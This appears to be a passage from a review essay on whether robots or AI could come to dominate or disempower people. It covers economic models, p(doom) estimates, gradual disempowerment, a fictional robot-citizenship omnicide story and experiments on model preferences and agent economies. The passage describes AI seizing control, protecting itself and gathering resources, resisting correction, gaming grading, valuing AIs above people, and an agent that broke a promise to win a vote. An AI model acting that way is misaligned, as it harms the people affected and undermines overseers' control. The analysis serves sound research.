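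Edhan and Hellman find a related pattern in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, where investors in automation rely partly on workers' savings. Investors can do best by starting to reduce this reliance while the savings still bring a net benefit, because they foresee that workers' incomes will shrink. Under stronger assumptions, the reliance ends within a finite time. This result concerns finance rather than food, but it shows that support can start to fall before people stop being useful.

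Biology has an example of the final step. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni cites the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria altogether, after more than a billion years of partnership, once it had acquired another way of doing their essential work.

Learning can also save robots from a collapse. In the example with *m* at 2, 0.110 units of robots remain after five rounds, though hardly any people are left. If the robots could do without people from then on, their number would recover, and only people would die out.

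People who see the change coming have a reason to stop it while robots still need them. Stopping it could leave both people and robots worse off than if robots kept paying people, but people can't rely on a promise that robots will later have no reason to keep. Mohseni concludes that a binding commitment is most likely to work if people obtain it while they still have leverage. The commitment would also have to hold later, when robots might be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

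The outcome may depend partly on luck. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, AI systems recover from failures partly on their own and partly with human help. A larger human population can give more help, so the AI population benefits more from helping people. The human population grows at first, but to avoid decline, it has to become large enough to encourage sufficient helpful behaviour before AI becomes so abundant that its harmful behaviour reduces human numbers.

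Two runs with the same starting point and parameters ended in opposite ways. In one run, five failures during the first human generation slowed the growth of the AI population, and people went on to multiply without limit. In the other, only one failure occurred, and people declined towards zero. Across 1,000 random sequences of failures, people prevailed within ten generations in 52 percent. That percentage depends on the chosen parameters, but an early delay in the growth of AI could matter in the same way for people whom robots still partly need.

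## Judging whether robots would come to dominate

The models assume that robots already control how output is shared. People, their companies and their governments control this today, so anyone judging the assumption needs an account of how robots could gain control and why people wouldn't take it back.

Delegating decisions to robots does not make them dominant if people can still overrule them, as when a minister can overrule the software that allocates a country's electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. More automation alone does not show either. By this test, people could be numerous and well off but still permanently disempowered, because their comfort would depend on decisions they could no longer change.

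### Takeover by advanced AI

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) takes its title from a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The paper starts from transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. A takeover happens when such AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. A takeover includes robot dominance but also covers military and political decisions.

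Growiec and Prettner count a voluntary handover of control to AI as a takeover, as well as a sudden seizure. Competition could lead to a handover, because companies that let AI decide can cut costs and move faster, and their competitors then have to follow or lose business. The other reason Growiec and Prettner give is the way developers train AI, which fits a sudden seizure better. Systems that earn rewards for results may learn to pursue reward by any available means, and almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. People and AI could then come into conflict over energy and raw materials. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities grow much faster than human ones.

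What happens next depends on alignment, which here means that the AI's goals are compatible with long-run human flourishing. It also depends on corrigibility, which means that the AI accepts corrections to its goals as circumstances change. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that transformative AI arrives, *p*<sub>2</sub> that it then takes over, *p*<sub>3</sub> that it is misaligned from the start, and *p*<sub>4</sub> that an initially aligned AI is not corrigible. Then

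$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

The probability of a takeover is only the first part, *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. Three of the paper's illustrative cases show how much the two can differ.

| *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | *p*<sub>3</sub> | *p*<sub>4</sub> | Takeover | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
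| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 15% |

The last case has by far the highest chance of a takeover and the lowest chance of doom. A low p(doom) can therefore reflect confidence that people will stay in control, or that AI will treat them well after they lose it.

An AI meant to benefit people could still harm them. It might maximise a measure of human consumption that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, and then stop supplying it. The measure might also include something lethal or leave out side effects that build up slowly, or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the machines. As in Pueyo's argument about food, a shortage of one essential good can be fatal however large people's share of output is.

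### How much risk faster growth would justify

Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and by perhaps 20 to 30 percent with one, because slow human decisions no longer hold it back. At 1.75 percent, consumption doubles in about 40 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in a little over two. They then ask what chance of immediate extinction an impartial planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange. The planner measures welfare as

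$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{C(t)^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}\,dt.$$

*C* is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The parameter θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the fraction becomes the logarithm of *C*. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is welfare without a takeover and *W<sub>A</sub>* is welfare under a perfectly aligned AI, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − *W*<sub>0</sub>/*W<sub>A</sub>*.

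With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the answer depends almost entirely on θ.

| θ | Acceptable chance of extinction, as published | The same, if people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. At that value, welfare cannot exceed 2 however much people consume, so those who are already comfortable gain little from explosive growth but lose everything if they die.

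The last column is there because the published results fit only if people now consume about 47,000 times subsistence. The 47,000 is probably annual consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at $1 a year. Even a ratio of 100 is high, since it puts subsistence at $470 a year for someone who consumes $47,000. With that ratio, the acceptable risk at a θ of 1.5 is about 22 times higher than the published figure.

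Correcting either of two other assumptions would instead make a takeover less attractive and lower the acceptable risk. First, the calculation uses the historical growth rate for the case where people stay in control, although the paper predicts that transformative AI would speed up growth even then. Second, it assumes that energy won't limit growth after a takeover, whereas in Korinek's model some fixed factor always limits growth.

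A related result holds up better. With θ at 1, the value in the table at which growth is most valuable, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. If people now consume 100 times subsistence, the figure is still about 77 percent. This supports the paper's conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety, provided the danger is anywhere near 10 percent. The calculation can't show how large the danger is, because the probabilities are inputs.

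Much of the disagreement about takeover is over whether AI will be a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Growiec and Prettner cite a survey by Field (2025) that finds AI experts split into these two camps. Those who see AI as a tool would set *p*<sub>2</sub> close to zero, because a tool does only what its owners allow. Growiec and Prettner reply that keeping people in charge would forgo so much growth that somebody would eventually let AI make the decisions. This is a good reason to expect pressure to hand over control, but societies do give up growth for safety, for instance by requiring years of drug trials.

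A sudden takeover would also endanger the robots as long as they depend on people to maintain power lines and chip plants. This dependence gives AI systems that plan ahead a reason to wait until robots can build and repair robots, and it gives people time to notice what is happening. It doesn't rule out a takeover, because AI systems might pay or force people to keep doing the work.

### Losing control without a takeover

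*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educate them and give them a say. That reason weakens if the state is funded by taxes on AI profits instead. Firms that no longer need workers or human managers also have less reason to serve people. AI could produce much of what people read and watch, which might make it harder for them to organise against these changes.

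Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without economic importance have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their income. As in Ely and Szentes's market, this can happen without the machines having plans of their own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

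Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will lose their wages, but some will still own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, rapid copying of the systems might push those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax away more than half of the wages and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

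For everybody outside that small group, the difference might matter little. Owners who commanded enough robots could divide resources by any of the models' rules, and people whose work they didn't need would have no more leverage over them than over the robots. But the owners might care about other people, or fear them, in ways that robots might not. Stopping a few people from gaining that much power would also require measures, such as limits on who may command AI systems, that differ from those for keeping robots under control.

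Davidson's reply assumes that owning property and holding office will keep giving people real power. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts this in an interview published by Wilbin. He points out that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet became figureheads with little room to act. The example supports the idea that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. It is weaker evidence that power can fade quietly, because in England the change took a civil war, the execution of one king in 1649 and the overthrow of another in 1688.

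Davidson also builds the strongest version of the argument he can, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival powers compete. People who hand more decisions to slightly misaligned AI gain an advantage over those who are more careful, while humanity as a whole controls a shrinking share of the economy. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as good a use of resources as any.

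This story requires AI that remains somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power. Davidson doubts this would last, since millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment. Either they would succeed, or they would be secretly sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be an AI takeover. He allows that they might also fail without sabotaging it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that people in gradual scenarios hardly fight back. In these scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, as when lost income leads to lost influence. Jedlička also expects feedback in the other direction, through protest, political movements and countries that adopt AI at different speeds. People also react to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, and fear of losing control to AI could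 likewise cause upheaval before any control is lost.

This is a convincing criticism of any model in which people lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A conflict over AI could lead to strict limits on it, but could also push governments to let it make military decisions in order to win.

### When robots become citizens

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, contains a story in which robots gain control largely by legal means. From 2027, humanoid robots become common helpers, and many people come to see them as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether the robots are sentient, and some countries later give them legal rights. Politicians begin to promise to follow an AI's advice, and AI systems later run for office themselves.

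By the time robots in the story outnumber human voters and consumers, people have no peaceful way to change course. Covering farmland with solar panels then earns more than growing food on it. Food runs short, robots kill the people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years, though no one set out to kill humanity. In terms of Korinek's model, robots outbid people for a fixed factor, land, after people have lost the political power to reserve any of it.

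Critch and Tsimerman present the story as something to avoid, not as a forecast, and its timetable already looks too fast. They suggest that robots might make up 2 percent of the humanoid figures in big cities. In a city of ten million people, that would be about 200,000 robots, more than five times the number Counterpoint counted as shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. But the sequence of events doesn't depend on the dates.

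The most questionable step in the story is robots getting the vote. People still control the law at that stage, and they could let robots own property or make contracts without letting them vote. The distinction matters because, if robots can vote, factories can make new voters. If a country with 50 million human voters gave the vote to 100,000 robots, and the number of robots doubled every year, they would be in the majority after nine years. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to deny AI systems a right to copy themselves would also help here.

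Robots might also become rich without ever voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to its proposal for AI-run companies. It answers that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can tax these companies and give the money to people who lose their jobs. It adds that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. But a tax is also a political remedy, and it depends on the kind of government that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

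### How AI systems choose in experiments

All of these routes would be less dangerous if AI systems reliably gave weight to people's interests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined language models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to pick the better of two. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, because order can affect the answer.

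They then fitted a scale on which each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). If *d* is the average value of *x* minus that of *y*, and *v* is the sum of their two variances, the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. Such a scale fits well only if the choices are consistent.

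Larger models had more consistent preferences. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also report cases in which models valued AI systems above people. When they retrained a model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, its political bias decreased, including in situations the training had not covered.

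Consistent answers are evidence of a stable ranking of outcomes, which is more than many people expected of language models in early 2025. But a stable ranking can be good or bad for people. The questions were also hypothetical. The models had to answer "A" or "B", their answers had no effect, and they gave up nothing for the outcome they chose. The retraining result is encouraging because it suggests developers can change such rankings while they still control the training.

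In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues studied whether AI systems favour AI-written descriptions over human ones. The question arises in everyday business, where an AI system that picks products or job applicants usually works from written descriptions. The researchers warn that such a bias could become discrimination against humans in general. The final version of the experiment used 109 products, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots. A person and five language models each described every item, and the same five models then chose between the human description and an AI one.

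In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. Human judges chose them only 36 percent of the time, so by human standards they weren't better.

Żatuchin then tested whether models favour their own writing beyond their general preference for AI text. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points, but could have missed a smaller one. The order of the texts had a much larger effect. In half of the runs that recorded order, it alone decided at least 40 percent of the items, and one model picked the second text about nine times in ten.

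The models therefore seem to share a preference for a style of writing rather than for AIs as such. A seller can get round the bias by having an AI write the description, and people without access to good AI tools would suffer most. This could shift income between people on a large scale, but that is very different from robots keeping resources for themselves.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave AI agents resources to divide in 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models and lasting up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day to upkeep and a little more each time it used its language model, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day there were three computer-security tasks, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, but had no instructions about whether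 to cooperate.

In the main comparison, the agents in 12 worlds elected a leader. In half of these worlds the leader assigned the tasks, and in the other half the software assigned them at random, so the leader had no power. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for access to tasks and one for energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Giving leaders power over tasks raised the average by 0.085, mostly by making energy more unequal, and leaders gave themselves many more tasks than they would have received at random. But fewer days passed without any assignment, and the longest periods an agent went without work became shorter.

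The agents also helped one another. In 34 cases, an agent that lacked the energy for its next day's upkeep received some from another, and 30 of these recipients survived the day. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang changed the rules so that running out of energy had no effect. Agents made only one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but they still competed for tasks. In one exchange, an agent promised another a task in return for its vote, won the election, broke the promise and later admitted it.

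These worlds contained no people, so the results can't show how AI agents would treat people. They do support the idea, found in models of robot dominance, that control over how resources are divided affects the outcome separately from production and titles. The worlds were also very poor, and agents in a growing economy might behave differently. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents earned only about 40 percent of what they paid in daily upkeep and survived for 11 days on average.

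### From experimental choices to control of resources

Experiments like these measure what AI systems tend to choose. Dominance also requires the power to act on those choices and to keep that power when people object. A language model that ranks its own survival above a person's can do little to act on that ranking without access to money, machines or weapons. An AI that doesn't favour itself could still leave people with nothing if its owners had told it to maximise output and people contributed nothing to that output.

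Another limitation is that the models tested in the first two experiments date from early 2025 or before. Developers have since trained much more capable systems in different ways, and the newer systems' preferences might be better or worse for people.

A closer test would give AI agents a real budget, such as computing time, to divide between human teams and other AI agents over several months. The experimenters could vary how useful the human teams' work was to the agents. If the teams' share fell to zero along with their usefulness, the agents would be following the division rule that leads to extinction in the interchangeable case. If the share levelled off above zero, the agents would be giving people something for their own sake, at least under those conditions. The experimenters could then try to withdraw the agents' authority over the budget and see whether the agents complied. The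 results could still mislead if the agents recognised that they were being tested.

### What the forecasts measure

Published estimates of p(doom) range from near 0 to near 100 percent. Growiec and Prettner list the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) at 0.38 percent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent, Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. These estimates aren't strictly comparable because they refer to different periods and disasters.

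Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning is about loss of control, which people might survive, and "high" does not specify a probability. Christiano's knowledge of how developers train these systems is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it helps him less in judging how quickly governments and companies would respond.

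Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put that response at the centre of *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. Their argument counts mainly against a sudden takeover that depends on companies and governments adopting AI quickly. It is less reassuring about a gradual loss of control, because institutions would be handing over that control themselves and could do so at their own pace.

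The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are much later than Christiano's but refer to a different event. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, about half a year ago, so its forecasts may be out of date.

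This milestone measures ability, and it is demanding because a single occupation in which people stay ahead would delay it. An AI could take over without being the best at every office job. AI could also reach the milestone while people kept full control of it, or while robots still depended on people for repairs and construction. Someone could therefore consistently accept both the panel's dates and Christiano's warning.

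In the notation of Growiec and Prettner, the panel's answers mostly concern when the event with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> might happen. Christiano's warning concerns *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, and estimates of p(doom) concern all four probabilities together. A forecast of robot dominance would need a more specific question, such as how likely it is that by 2040 some AI system will allocate a large country's electricity and that country's government will have tried and failed to overrule it.
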